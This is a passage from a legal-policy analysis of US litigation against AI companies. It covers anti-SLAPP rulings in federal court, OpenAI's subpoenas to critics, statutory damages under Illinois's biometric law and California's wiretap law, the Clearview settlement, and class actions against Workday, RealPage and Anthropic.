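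### Whether the laws work in federal court

A company can often avoid a state's anti-SLAPP law by suing in federal court, which it can usually do if the critic lives in another state and more than $75,000 is at stake. Federal courts apply state law to the substance of such a case but follow their own procedure, and anti-SLAPP laws mix substance and procedure. The appeals court covering Georgia and Florida refuses to apply them, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has applied parts of that state's law since 1999.

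In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit took away one of the main benefits of anti-SLAPP motions in federal court, the right to appeal immediately if the motion fails. According to Jenner & Block's *An Erie October Surprise*, the case began as an argument over parking spaces at a San Diego pizzeria and grew until the pizzeria and a marketing agency were suing each other. The agency moved to strike the pizzeria's claims, lost and appealed. In *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone* (Murguia, Bennett and Bress, 2025), all eleven judges rejected immediate appeals, reversing a rule that had stood since 2003. Critics whose motions fail may now have to go through a trial before they can appeal. *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal* (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the motion itself is still available in federal court for now.

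Apart from the fee award, little of California's anti-SLAPP law still applies in federal court. Federal judges in California already allow discovery when an anti-SLAPP motion depends on disputed facts. A concurring opinion described the fee award as "all that really remains" and argued that federal courts shouldn't apply that either, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again*. Less than a week after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, another federal appeals court held that defendants can appeal immediately under the same California law.

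The Supreme Court then further weakened the laws' position in federal court. *Berk v. Choy*, decided in January 2026, concerned a Delaware rule that patients suing for malpractice must file a medical expert's statement with their complaint. The Court held that the rule does not apply in federal court because federal rules already govern what a claimant must provide at the start (Chance and Cuff, *Supreme Court Ruling Signals Trouble Ahead for Anti-SLAPP Statutes in Federal Court*, 2026). Ehrlich argues in *How Berk v. Choy validates 25 years of Ninth Circuit dissents* (2026) that the same reasoning applies equally to California's law, which also requires a claimant to show some evidence early. The argument is strong, but the Court has not adopted it. In June it declined to hear the pizzeria case (Mealey's, *U.S. High Court Won't Review Dismissal Of Appeal*, 2026). In October it turned down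 *Wealthy, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Spencer Cornelia, et al* (2026), which directly raised the question of whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply in federal court.

### Critics, researchers and OpenAI's subpoenas

Anti-SLAPP law has protected researchers from a technology company. X, Elon Musk's social network, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the nonprofit reported on hate speech there. X alleged that the way the group collected posts breached a contract, and sought millions of dollars for lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco struck X's state-law claims, writing that the case was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. The judge treated the contract claim as a response to the reports, which matters because an AI developer could bring a similar claim against researchers who test its chatbot in ways its terms forbid.

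A subpoena is a different kind of legal demand, which orders someone to hand over evidence even if they are not a party to the case. In 2025, during its litigation with Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas on nonprofits that had criticised the company or campaigned for AI regulation. They included Encode, which had supported California's SB 53, and the Midas Project. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the Midas Project's founder said OpenAI had demanded all the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, among others.

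OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had sided with Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He added that OpenAI was not suing Encode. Wanting to know whether a rival is paying its critics may be reasonable, but James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it "really hard" to see the relevance to the Musk case. He said in The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that the groups would face large legal bills whether they complied with the subpoenas or fought them.

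California's anti-SLAPP law did not cover these subpoenas. It allows a court to strike a claim, and a subpoena is not a claim against the person who receives it. For that reason, a California appeals court refused to apply the law to subpoenas in *Tendler v. www.jewishsurvivors.blogspot.com* (2008). The nonprofits could ask a federal judge to narrow or cancel the subpoenas, and the First Amendment gives some protection to a campaign group's internal messages. The judge could also order OpenAI to pay if the subpoenas imposed an undue burden, but the nonprofits were not guaranteed to recover their legal fees.

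Legislators could close much of this gap. California already makes the losing side pay the other's legal fees in some disputes over out-of-state subpoenas that seek to identify anonymous internet users. A similar rule for subpoenas to campaigners and journalists who are not parties to a case would discourage companies from making sweeping requests.

### AI companies that claim to be the speaker

An AI company can also use anti-SLAPP laws against the people suing it, by arguing that its model's output is protected speech. If its motion for early dismissal succeeds, the claimant must pay the company's lawyers, who may charge far more than the claimant's own.

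Companies have had limited success with anti-SLAPP motions. DeviantArt, which artists sued along with other companies over AI image generators, moved to strike claims about the use of the artists' names in advertising. A federal judge denied the motion in February 2024 (Law360, *Judge Says AI Publicity Claims Fall Within Exception To Anti-SLAPP Statute*, 2024). California's anti-SLAPP law exempts some lawsuits brought in the public interest, which can include class actions that seek the same relief for everyone. It also exempts many claims over what a business says to promote its own products, so a developer that exaggerates its chatbot's safety in an advert may not be able to use the law.

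NeoCortext, the maker of the face-swapping app Reface, filed an anti-SLAPP motion against Kyland Young, a reality television contestant who sued over the app's use of his image. A federal judge in Los Angeles denied the motion in September 2023. NeoCortext could still appeal immediately at that time, so Young had to wait fifteen months until the Ninth Circuit upheld the denial in December 2024. The pizzeria ruling has since ended such immediate appeals in the Ninth Circuit's federal courts, which helps people suing AI companies as much as it hurts critics whom companies sue.

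Some developers have not filed anti-SLAPP motions even when doing so seemed to suit them. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false AI-generated statements that it had faced a lawsuit for deceptive sales. Anti-SLAPP motions are routine in defamation cases, and Georgia and Minnesota both have strong anti-SLAPP laws, but neither OpenAI nor Google filed one, according to Vu (2025), in *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*. Both developers moved their cases to federal court, where the state laws might not apply. OpenAI later won in a Georgia state court through ordinary procedure. The judge found, among other things, that the journalist had quickly realised the statement was false and that Walters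 had suffered no harm.

Character.AI made the speech argument without an anti-SLAPP law. It asked the judge in Megan Garcia's case to dismiss her claims under the First Amendment, comparing its chatbots to video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). When the judge refused in May 2025, the company had no automatic right to appeal immediately, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by a free-speech group that criticises the ruling. Under California's state-court procedure, Character.AI could have halted Garcia's access to its records and then paused her claims by appealing, even if it eventually lost.

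It would first have had to show that the chatbot's messages concerned a public issue. In *FilmOn v. DoubleVerify* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to protect confidential reports that a company sold to advertisers, because the reports did not contribute to public debate, even if their topic was public. A private conversation between a chatbot and a teenager seems even further from public debate. Families can also argue that they are suing over the product's design and the company's failure to warn, which makes the speech argument harder to win.

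### Could a similar procedure help claimants?

Early screening works well for SLAPP defendants because a judge can often decide the motion from the critic's statement and a few documents. The company that sued should already have evidence of any falsehood about its own business, so freezing discovery usually does it little harm. Most people suing an AI developer need discovery to get their evidence. If Garcia had needed to prove within 60 days that a design fault caused her son's death, without seeing the company's safety tests or internal messages, she would probably have lost.

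But some claims against AI companies depend mainly on evidence the user already has. A screenshot can show that a companion chatbot failed to disclose that it was software, and Microsoft's emails to its 365 subscribers show what it told them about the Classic plan. For these claims, a law could let the user file a short motion with the documents and give the company 60 days to produce evidence for a defence. If it had none, the judge would decide for the user and order the company to pay the user's lawyer. Courts can already decide claims without a trial when the facts are clear, so the benefit would come from the deadline and the guarantee that the company pays a winning user's lawyer.

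For claims that depend on the developer's records, the law would need to require early disclosure instead of freezing discovery. If a user's chat logs suggested a design fault, the developer could be required to hand over a specified set of test results and safety reports before the judge screened the claim. The company would also have a right to a jury, so the judge could not give the user an early win by choosing between conflicting experts. A rejected job applicant might therefore get the hiring software's test results within months but still need a full trial to prove that the software discriminated.

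## Fixed sums per violation: statutory damages

Early disclosure can help someone prove what an AI company did, but not how much the harm was worth. If hiring software scans an applicant's face without her permission, she loses no money, and two expert witnesses could value the scan very differently. Statutory damages avoid this problem because the legislature fixes a sum per violation or per person, and a claimant who proves the violation collects it without proving how much she lost. The shoppers who sued Kohl's over misleading discounts could not claim a fixed sum, so their case failed when nobody could calculate a refund.

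Even when a statute sets a fixed sum per violation, a plaintiff in US federal court must still show a concrete injury to have standing. European courts usually require proof of some damage, such as distress, before they award money for misuse of data.

### What the main American laws pay

| Law | A dispute about AI it could cover | Fixed sum | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) | Software that scans faces or voices without written consent | $1,000 if negligent; $5,000 if reckless or intentional | Usually per person |
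| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Marketing calls in an AI-generated voice | $500; up to $1,500 if wilful | Per call or text |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | A screening company that wilfully ignores the accuracy rules | $100 to $1,000 | Per person |
| Copyright Act | Copying books to train a model | $750 to $30,000; up to $150,000 if wilful | Per work, if the owner registered it in time |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | An AI vendor that listens in on a customer's call | $5,000, or triple the actual damages if that is more | Per violation |
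| Federal Wiretap Act | The same, where no party to the call consented | $10,000, or $100 a day if that is more | Per person |

The total owed depends as much on what the law counts, such as calls or books, as on the amount it sets for each. A company that makes twenty illegal marketing calls to one person owes at least $10,000. A developer that unlawfully copies twenty of a novelist's registered books normally owes at least $15,000, which helps explain why Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. California's companion chatbot law also sets a minimum of $1,000 per violation.

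### Why a lawyer takes the case

Suppose a company's unlawful conduct costs 100,000 people $50 each. A class action would cost $3 million to bring and has a 60% chance of success, and the lawyer would receive 25% of the recovery. The lawyer's expected fee is the chance of winning, times the lawyer's share, times the number of people, times the award for each:

Actual damages: 0.6 × 0.25 × 100,000 × $50 = $750,000

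Statutory damages of $1,000: 0.6 × 0.25 × 100,000 × $1,000 = $15 million

No lawyer would spend $3 million to earn $750,000, but many would spend it to earn $15 million. The lawyer would break even at $200 per person, so $1,000 is five times what this class needs to attract one. A class of 10,000 people with the same legal costs would still not find a lawyer, because the expected fee would be only $1.5 million. A single fixed sum is therefore more than large classes need to attract a lawyer, and it can be too low for small ones.

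The company in the example would pay $100 million for $5 million of harm. One defence of such a ratio is that companies often escape liability for their violations. If victims discover and prove only one violation in twenty, a company that pays twenty times the harm for that one pays, on average, an amount equal to the harm it causes. But nobody knows the detection rate, and legislators didn't derive these sums from one.

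### Illinois's experiment with face and fingerprint scans

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) is the best test of statutory damages. It requires a company to give notice and get written consent before it collects a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, and to publish a schedule for deleting the data. The two sums it sets as damages have not changed since 2008, but courts and legislators have changed who can claim them and how often.

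For years, hardly anyone sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Maatman and Riley (2026), who defend companies in class actions, count about two lawsuits a year from 2008 through 2016 in *DMCAR Trend #4*. It was unclear then whether a missing consent form was enough to sue on. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that it was in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), in which a mother sued because an amusement park had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent.

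Lawyers learned from the lawsuit over Facebook's photo tagging how much such a claim could earn. A federal judge refused to approve a $550 million settlement because it looked too small, then approved one for $650 million in February 2021. The class had about 6.9 million members, so $1,000 each would have come to $6.9 billion. About 1.6 million people filed claims and received roughly $400 each, and their lawyers received $97.5 million.

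In February 2023, two rulings by the Illinois Supreme Court made the potential sums much larger. The first gave people five years to sue. The second came two weeks later in *Cothron v. White Castle*. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain, had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use a work computer. The court held by four votes to three that a company breaks the law with every scan it takes without signed consent. An employee who scanned in and out on 250 days a year for five years could therefore count 2,500 violations, worth $2.5 million at the lower rate.

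White Castle estimated that it could owe its 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. The court's majority said that judges could award less and suggested that legislators address the issue. The company eventually settled for about $9.4 million, or just under $1,000 per worker before legal fees. Fear of a huge theoretical total still leads companies to settle, even though that total can be nearly two thousand times what they end up paying.

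Illinois changed the rule in August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same fingerprint from the same person by the same method, it now commits a single violation and owes that person at most one award. Claimants' lawyers hurried to file before the governor signed the bill because it was unclear whether the limit would apply to cases already in court, according to Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026).

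Three federal judges held that the change to damages under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) did not apply to pending cases. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reversed them in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA* (2026) explains that the legislature had rewritten only the section on damages, not the one on companies' duties. Under Illinois law, a change to remedies can apply to pending cases, while a change to duties applies only to the future. The ruling doesn't bind Illinois's own courts, and Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) notes that the state's Supreme Court could still disagree.

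Maatman and Riley count 362 lawsuits invoking BIPA in 2022, 417 in 2023, 427 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. Filings therefore fell by about 65% in 2025, the first full year of the new limit. The rush to file in 2024 probably exaggerates the drop, and some employers had introduced consent forms by 2025. But companies' duties were the same in both years, so the drop is fairly strong evidence that the size of the award determines how many cases lawyers bring.

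The limit gives less protection to a company with millions of users. Sidley's *Biometric Litigation Risks Endure Even Post BIPA Amendment* (2024) predicted that lawyers would look for larger classes, and Pierson's *Illinois’ Newly Tamed Biometric Privacy Law Still Has Teeth* reports a later surge of suits against companies including Microsoft and Walmart. Young's *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (2026) reports that a class action over face scans of photos on iPhones could cost Apple $32.5 billion. That equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, regardless of how many scans were made of each person.

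Settlements over AI hiring software have been smaller. The video-interview software company HireVue agreed to pay $3.75 million to settle claims covering Illinois residents who completed its interviews from 2017 to June 2026. Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026) estimates about $150 for each person who claims. That is well below $1,000, but an applicant who had to prove a financial loss from the scan would probably have received nothing.

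### Whether companies changed what they do

Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, nine months after a court approved the settlement, and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so BIPA was at most one of its reasons.

Other companies kept products out of Illinois. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo there, because the dog recognises its owner's face. In 2018, Google blocked users in Illinois and Texas from an app feature that matched selfies with paintings. Amazon left out the same two states when it added face recognition to Ring doorbells in 2025. These companies took the laws seriously, but their customers went without the products even though the laws required only consent.

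All these examples involve large companies that journalists watch. It is much harder to tell how many ordinary employers began asking workers for consent, because employers that comply do not appear in court records.

In Texas and Washington, only the attorney general can enforce the state's biometric law. The Texas penalty can reach $25,000 per violation, and Google withheld its selfie feature there four years before the state brought its first case. Meta settled with Texas for $1.4 billion, and Google then agreed in 2025 to pay the state $1.375 billion over face and voice data, location tracking and private browsing. The two deals total about three times the $877 million that Facebook, Google, TikTok and Snap agreed to pay in the class settlements that the Seventh Circuit compared with Clearview's. But Texas has more than twice as many people as Illinois, and the Google deal covered more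 than biometric data.

Washington's 2017 law has had little visible effect and has produced no well-known case. It excludes data generated from photographs, which may exempt much face recognition. Since 2024, people there have been able to sue over biometric data under a separate health-privacy law, but that law sets no fixed sum and requires an injury to business or property. A warehouse worker whose employer takes fingerprints without consent has a realistic chance of finding a lawyer in Illinois, but in Texas or Washington would have to rely on the attorney general to act.

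### Clearview: when the damages exceed the company's value

Clearview AI runs a search engine for faces. It copied photographs from public websites, including social media, and used AI to turn each face into a set of measurements. A customer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of them, with links that may reveal the person's name, friends or religion. People sued after *The New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, and the courts combined eleven of the cases in Chicago.

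The class included almost anyone whose face was online. Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, so BIPA awards of $1,000 to 225,000 people, less than 2% of Illinois's population, would have equaled the company's entire value. It also had little cash, and the retired judge who mediated the talks said it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. Its investment and government contracts had dried up during the litigation, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. If it went bankrupt, secured creditors would be paid before the class.

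The first talks failed because the claimants wanted a large cash payment. In 2023 the two sides agreed to give the class the value of a 23% stake in Clearview instead, then estimated at $51.75 million. The class would collect if the company sold shares to the public, merged or found a buyer. A retired magistrate judge overseeing the deal could also sell the stake, or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval, if he did so by 30 September 2027. *Injury Equity* (Schaack, 2025) calls this arrangement a "future stakes settlement" and presents it as a way to recover money from companies that cannot pay a judgment.

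Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the fund. People in California, New York and Virginia, whose laws gave them weaker claims, would get five, and everyone else would get one. Suppose $35 million remained after fees, and 200,000 people in Illinois and 1.5 million in the one-share states claimed shares. The Illinois claimants would receive $100 each and the others $10 each.

None of the eight original class representatives accepted the deal. The lead lawyers replaced them with four people who did, all from the states with larger shares. A federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025, and two class members from elsewhere, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed. They argued that the deal did nothing to stop Clearview's face searches and might never pay anything. They also objected to giving victims a financial interest in the growth of the business that had invaded their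 privacy. Attorneys general from 24 states and the District of Columbia supported them, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

The Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval on 13 July 2026, but it rejected most of those objections. In *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), the court reasoned that Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model in a settlement, and that a trial might use up its money before it paid anyone. The court thought an uncertain stake could be better than a small claim in a bankruptcy. It also said legislators should decide whether a company may run such a search engine.

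The deal failed because nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who would get one share. Every extra dollar for Illinois class members came out of their part of the fund, yet all the representatives who approved the split benefited from it. The court accepted that a difference might be fair, since BIPA was the strongest law in the case, but it could not tell whether ten to one was fair. It told the trial judge to examine Clearview's revenue if a similar deal comes back. The lawyers can now negotiate a new settlement or continue towards trial. The class has received no money more than six years after the first lawsuits.

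The case helped change Clearview's conduct, but a separate lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) changed it more. The ACLU sued under BIPA for an injunction. Its 2022 settlement bars Clearview from giving private businesses access to the database unless it complies with BIPA, and requires an opt-out for Illinois residents. Clearview also gave up revenue that might have paid the class when it agreed to stop selling to most private customers.

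### Wiretap claims against chatbots and AI note-takers

California's wiretap law dates from 1967, when eavesdroppers tapped telephone lines. Claimants now use it to sue over software that handles customers' conversations. When someone types into a shop's chat window, the shop is a party to the conversation, so reading the messages normally doesn't count as eavesdropping. Claimants argue that the company supplying the chat software is an outsider that reads the messages without consent.

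Judges disagree about when a supplier counts as an outsider. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws* explains that some judges require an allegation that the supplier used the conversations for its own purposes, while others ask only whether it could have. A judge applied the second, broader test in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a case about Google's AI software for call centres. According to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), the callers did not have to allege that Google had actually used their calls for its own purposes.

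Results have varied since. ZwillGen describes a case that was allowed to proceed against ConverseNow, which takes restaurant orders by phone and allegedly used the calls to improve its AI. A judge in Illinois took the opposite view of a federal wiretap claim against RingCentral, treating the company's training of its own model as part of its ordinary business. According to Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California’s wiretap law*, claims against Otter.ai, which transcribes meetings, had survived a motion to dismiss by August 2026, and courts were considering similar claims against ChatGPT and Grok.

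A claim can survive that stage and fail later for lack of proof. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a customer sued over the chat feature on a shoe company's website. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that she lost in the Ninth Circuit because her evidence showed at most that the chat feature's vendor could read her messages, not that it had read them in transit. She would not have had to prove a loss to receive the fixed $5,000, but she still had to prove what the software did.

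Businesses complain that the same $5,000 rewards nuisance suits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026) quotes a business alliance that counted about 600 lawsuits under the law in early 2025 and 4,000 about 18 months later. One lawyer working alone targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento on behalf of another lawyer, who had visited their websites but was not a customer. Even a company certain to win may pay $10,000 to avoid the cost of defending such a claim.

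Most of those suits concern advertising trackers, not chat tools. They rely on a section about pen registers, devices that record which numbers a telephone dials. The committee's analysts thought these claims generally involved harmless website software, but found that wiretap claims often involved serious intrusions. In one case, patients alleged that a hospital website had sent Meta data showing when they logged in and which medical conditions they read about. SB 690 originally protected every ordinary business purpose, so it could have ended that kind of claim too.

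California legislators narrowed SB 690 and passed it on 28 August 2026 with no votes against. Under the bill, only the attorney general could bring pen-register claims over private businesses' websites. The governor had until 30 September to veto it. Without a veto, it would take effect in January 2027 and cover many pending cases, according to PPC Land's *California lawmakers pass SB 690 cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits* (2026). The bill would not affect claims that an AI vendor read or recorded a conversation. BakerHostetler's *Examining the Potential Effects of SB 690* found that claimants were already turning to such claims before the bill passed.

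### Who gets the money

Critics say lawyers benefit most. Legal Newsline (2026) cites a count by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, in which lawyers earned an average of $11.5 million in fees from BIPA class actions. A few very large settlements can dominate such an average. In the Facebook case, the lawyers took 15% of the fund. Claimants received about $1 billion less in total than they would have at $1,000 each, but far more than they could have proved they had lost.

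Demand letters are harder to defend on this ground. When a plumber pays $10,000 to settle a claim, the claimant and their lawyer share the money, and other visitors to the website get nothing.

### Ways to limit the total

A legislature can cap what a whole class recovers. Under the federal debt collection law, class members who rely on the fixed sum share at most $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. In the example of 100,000 people, a $500,000 cap would cut the lawyer's expected share to $75,000, so the case would depend on that law's separate rule that a losing defendant pays the claimant's lawyer. With a cap of $20 million, the company would pay a fifth of the original $100 million, and the lawyer would just break even without that rule.

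Illinois's limit of one award per person addresses a different problem, that a single failure could otherwise lead to thousands of awards, one for each scan. Each person can still recover $1,000, which makes a claim worth bringing, and a company can estimate its liability by counting the people affected.

A cure period gives a company time to fix a violation before anyone can claim the fixed sum. California's consumer privacy law gives companies 30 days to do this after data breach victims send a notice, if a cure is possible. A similar rule would suit the plumber, who could remove the tracker in an afternoon. But it would work badly for secret recording, because a company could record people until someone noticed, then stop and owe nothing.

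Judges can also reduce an award. BIPA's wording lets them award less than the full sum, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how large an award can be. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), a railway had overcharged two sisters 66 cents each, and the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty for each. It said a penalty violates due process only if it is "so severe and oppressive as to be wholly disproportioned to the offense".

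That test is easier to meet when millions of violations add up. In *Golan v. FreeEats.com* (2019), a company had made more than three million recorded calls to promote a film, and damages of $500 per call came to $1.6 billion. A federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's award of $10 per call, or about $32 million. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), the Ninth Circuit told a trial judge to consider whether $925 million for about 1.85 million calls was too much.

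Courts make these reductions only after a trial, and most companies settle long before one. A large developer can cite the cases to bargain down a claim for billions, but they don't help a small business facing a single $5,000 demand, because no court is likely to find that sum unconstitutional.

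## Class actions in the United States

Statutory damages reach billions of dollars mostly in class actions. The few people named in the lawsuit can represent the rest of the class only if a judge agrees that the claims are similar enough to decide together. AI makes this requirement easier to meet in some cases and harder in others. The largest AI class action to reach payment is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a $1.5 billion case brought by authors over pirated books.

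### From complaint to payment

A class action starts as an ordinary lawsuit by the named claimants. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss it, or to enforce a class waiver if the company's terms contain one. If the case survives, the claimants gather evidence and ask the judge to certify the class under Rule 23 of the federal court rules.

Rule 23(a) sets four requirements. The class must be too large for everyone to join the lawsuit by name, and its members must share at least one question whose answer would help decide all their claims. The named people's claims must be typical of the rest. They and their lawyers must represent the whole class adequately, and the Clearview settlement failed this last requirement.

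A class that wants money must normally also show, under Rule 23(b)(3), that the common questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives. Suppose 50,000 people subscribed to a chatbot whose maker advertised that it never stored messages. Whether it stored them is the same question for every subscriber. But if the law also requires each subscriber to prove that she saw the advert and relied on it, the court could face 50,000 short trials, and the judge may refuse to certify the class.

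After certification, the members receive a notice and a deadline for opting out. Someone who opts out can still sue alone. The result binds everyone else, including people who ignored the notice. Most certified cases then settle, and the judge must decide whether the settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate" after hearing any members who object. The judge also sets the lawyers' fee, because the members never negotiated one.

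An administrator then pays the members, who usually have to file a claim first. Some settlements share unclaimed money among the people who claimed, some return it to the company, and others give it to charities whose work relates to the case. Google once agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle a case over the sharing of users' search terms. More than $2 million would go to the lawyers and most of the rest to six organisations, while about 129 million class members would get nothing. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts in 2019 because it doubted whether the plaintiffs had standing to sue, and a later $23 million settlement paid people who filed claims.

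### One algorithm in place of many managers

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women accused the retailer of favouring men in pay and promotion. Five of the nine justices held that the women's claims had no common question. Local managers at some 3,400 stores had made the decisions at their own discretion, so knowing why one woman missed a promotion did little to explain why another did.

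If Wal-Mart had ranked every candidate with a single model, the women's experts could have tested it once, and the result would have mattered to every woman's claim. The women could also have used the same evidence about why the company chose the model and what the company knew about its faults. Legal scholars who study AI litigation expect this kind of shared evidence to make many claims easier to group.

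They also expect classes to be harder to certify where AI replaces something uniform. A bank that puts a misleading paragraph on its website misleads every reader in the same words. If a chatbot explains the account instead, each customer gets a different explanation, and a customer who asks again may get another. A judge might have to read the conversations to find out who was misled. But a chatbot that replaces human salespeople may not make a class any harder to certify, because salespeople also say different things to different customers.

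AI could also help a court sort out individual claims. Suppose a hospital's screening program missed tumours that a competent program would have caught. Experts could establish once that a second program is reliable, then run every patient's old scans through it. Courts are wary of statistical shortcuts. In the Wal-Mart case, the Supreme Court rejected sampling some claims and applying the average to everyone, which it called "Trial by Formula". Five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, it let meat-plant workers rely on the average time they spent putting on protective gear, because each of them could have used that evidence in an individual case. The patients would have a better argument than the Wal-Mart women did, because each would get an individual result.

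### What legislators could change

Legislators can make class certification easier by making the developer liable. If 300 employers license one hiring model and each sets its own pass mark, applicants who can sue only the employers may need 300 cases. They may need only one if the developer is liable for selling a biased model. Colorado's 2024 law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but only the attorney general could sue under it, so applicants could not use it to bring a class action.

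The second way is to require less proof of what the AI caused. An applicant in Massachusetts sued the pharmacy chain CVS over a HireVue video interview, which he said amounted to a lie detector test that state law bars employers from requiring. On his theory, everyone who took the interview had a claim, whatever score the software gave them. Illinois's biometric law works similarly, which is one reason it has produced so many class actions. The drawback is that a company can owe a lot of money to people its software treated fairly.

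Some harms can be detected across a group but not traced to individuals. Suppose a hiring model rejects 3,000 applicants over 40, and tests show that a fair model would have rejected about 2,400. The bias denied roughly 600 people an interview, but nobody can say which 600, because two fair models can reject different applicants. An applicant who sues alone has a one-in-five chance of being among them, and civil courts normally require proof that the harm was more likely than not. If a lost interview is worth $5,000, a class could recover $3 million and pay each of the 3,000 people $1,000. The company would pay for the harm it did, although the 600 people harmed would get too little and the other 2,400 would be compensated for a loss they did not suffer. Courts have mostly refused to divide damages this way in cases about toxic chemicals, so a legislature would probably have to authorise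 it.

Class actions are harder when no individual has a claim, because American law has no general rule that gives a class a claim none of its members has. For example, an image generator might sell just as well if any one amateur's photographs were removed, but be worthless if all the amateurs' photographs were. No single photographer could show that the developer profited from her pictures, even though the pictures together could account for most of its revenue.

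The scholars who favour class actions for AI harms acknowledge that these suits come after the damage, that they can reward lawyers for bringing weak claims, and that a government agency may be able to settle thousands of similar complaints more cheaply. They also warn that nearly every model has some measurable bias, so a law that prohibited any bias would be far too broad.

### Workday, RealPage and the chatbot makers

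Derek Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, and every employer rejected him. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, gave preliminary approval for his age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday argued that the applicants had different qualifications and had applied to different employers. The judge held that they shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation tools put older applicants at a disadvantage.

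The ruling supports the idea that using a single model makes people's claims similar, but the judge did not apply Rule 23. Claims under the age discrimination law proceed as collective actions, which have a looser test at this stage, and Workday can ask her to break up the group once she has seen the evidence. People must also opt in by filing a written consent. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. Most of those applicants do not know whether AI scored them, and few are likely to join a lawsuit. Mobley's race and disability claims are not part of the collective action, so he would need a Rule 23 class to bring them for other applicants.

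In the RealPage litigation, tenants allege that software that recommends rents to landlords used private data from competing landlords to push rents up together. The tenants can point to a single program, but the landlords reply that it only made recommendations and that each of them set its own rents. On that view, the case would depend on thousands of separate decisions. By October 2025, 26 companies had agreed to pay more than $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest apartment manager in the country. These settlements are weak evidence that the tenants could have won class certification over the landlords' objections, because a judge who certifies a class only for a settlement doesn't have to consider how a trial would work.

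A company's use of an algorithm does not guarantee a question common to the whole class. In August 2025 another federal judge in San Francisco, James Donato, refused to certify a class of about 119,000 Black, Hispanic and Asian mortgage applicants who accused Wells Fargo of discrimination, partly through its automated underwriting. He was not persuaded that common evidence could prove why the bank had treated each applicant as it did.

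Most consumer and privacy suits against chatbot makers have not reached class certification. In May 2024 a judge dismissed an early privacy case against OpenAI, after criticising a complaint so long and digressive that he could hardly tell what it alleged. ChatGPT users who sue now must also get past a class waiver. Subscribers who complain about Claude's usage limits face no such waiver, and their claims look unusually uniform. They bought the same few plans, and Anthropic has records of what each person paid and used. A judge could also largely decide Anthropic's defence, that subscribers misread its promises, for all of them at once. The claims of families who blame ChatGPT for deaths are much more individual. Each depends on months of private conversation and one person's medical history, so the families are bringing separate cases and coordinating them to share the work.

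### Why a judge certified the pirated-books class

Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, which copyright law allows, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025). The writers had lost their broadest claim. Their remaining claim, over the pirated downloads, was better suited to a class action because downloading a pirated file is the same act whoever wrote the book.

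In July 2025 Judge Alsup certified a class of people and companies who owned the right to copy books that Anthropic had taken from two pirate sites, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The *Order on Class Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes about five million files from the first site and two million from the second. Anthropic said it would be a nightmare to work out which books these were and who owned the rights to them.

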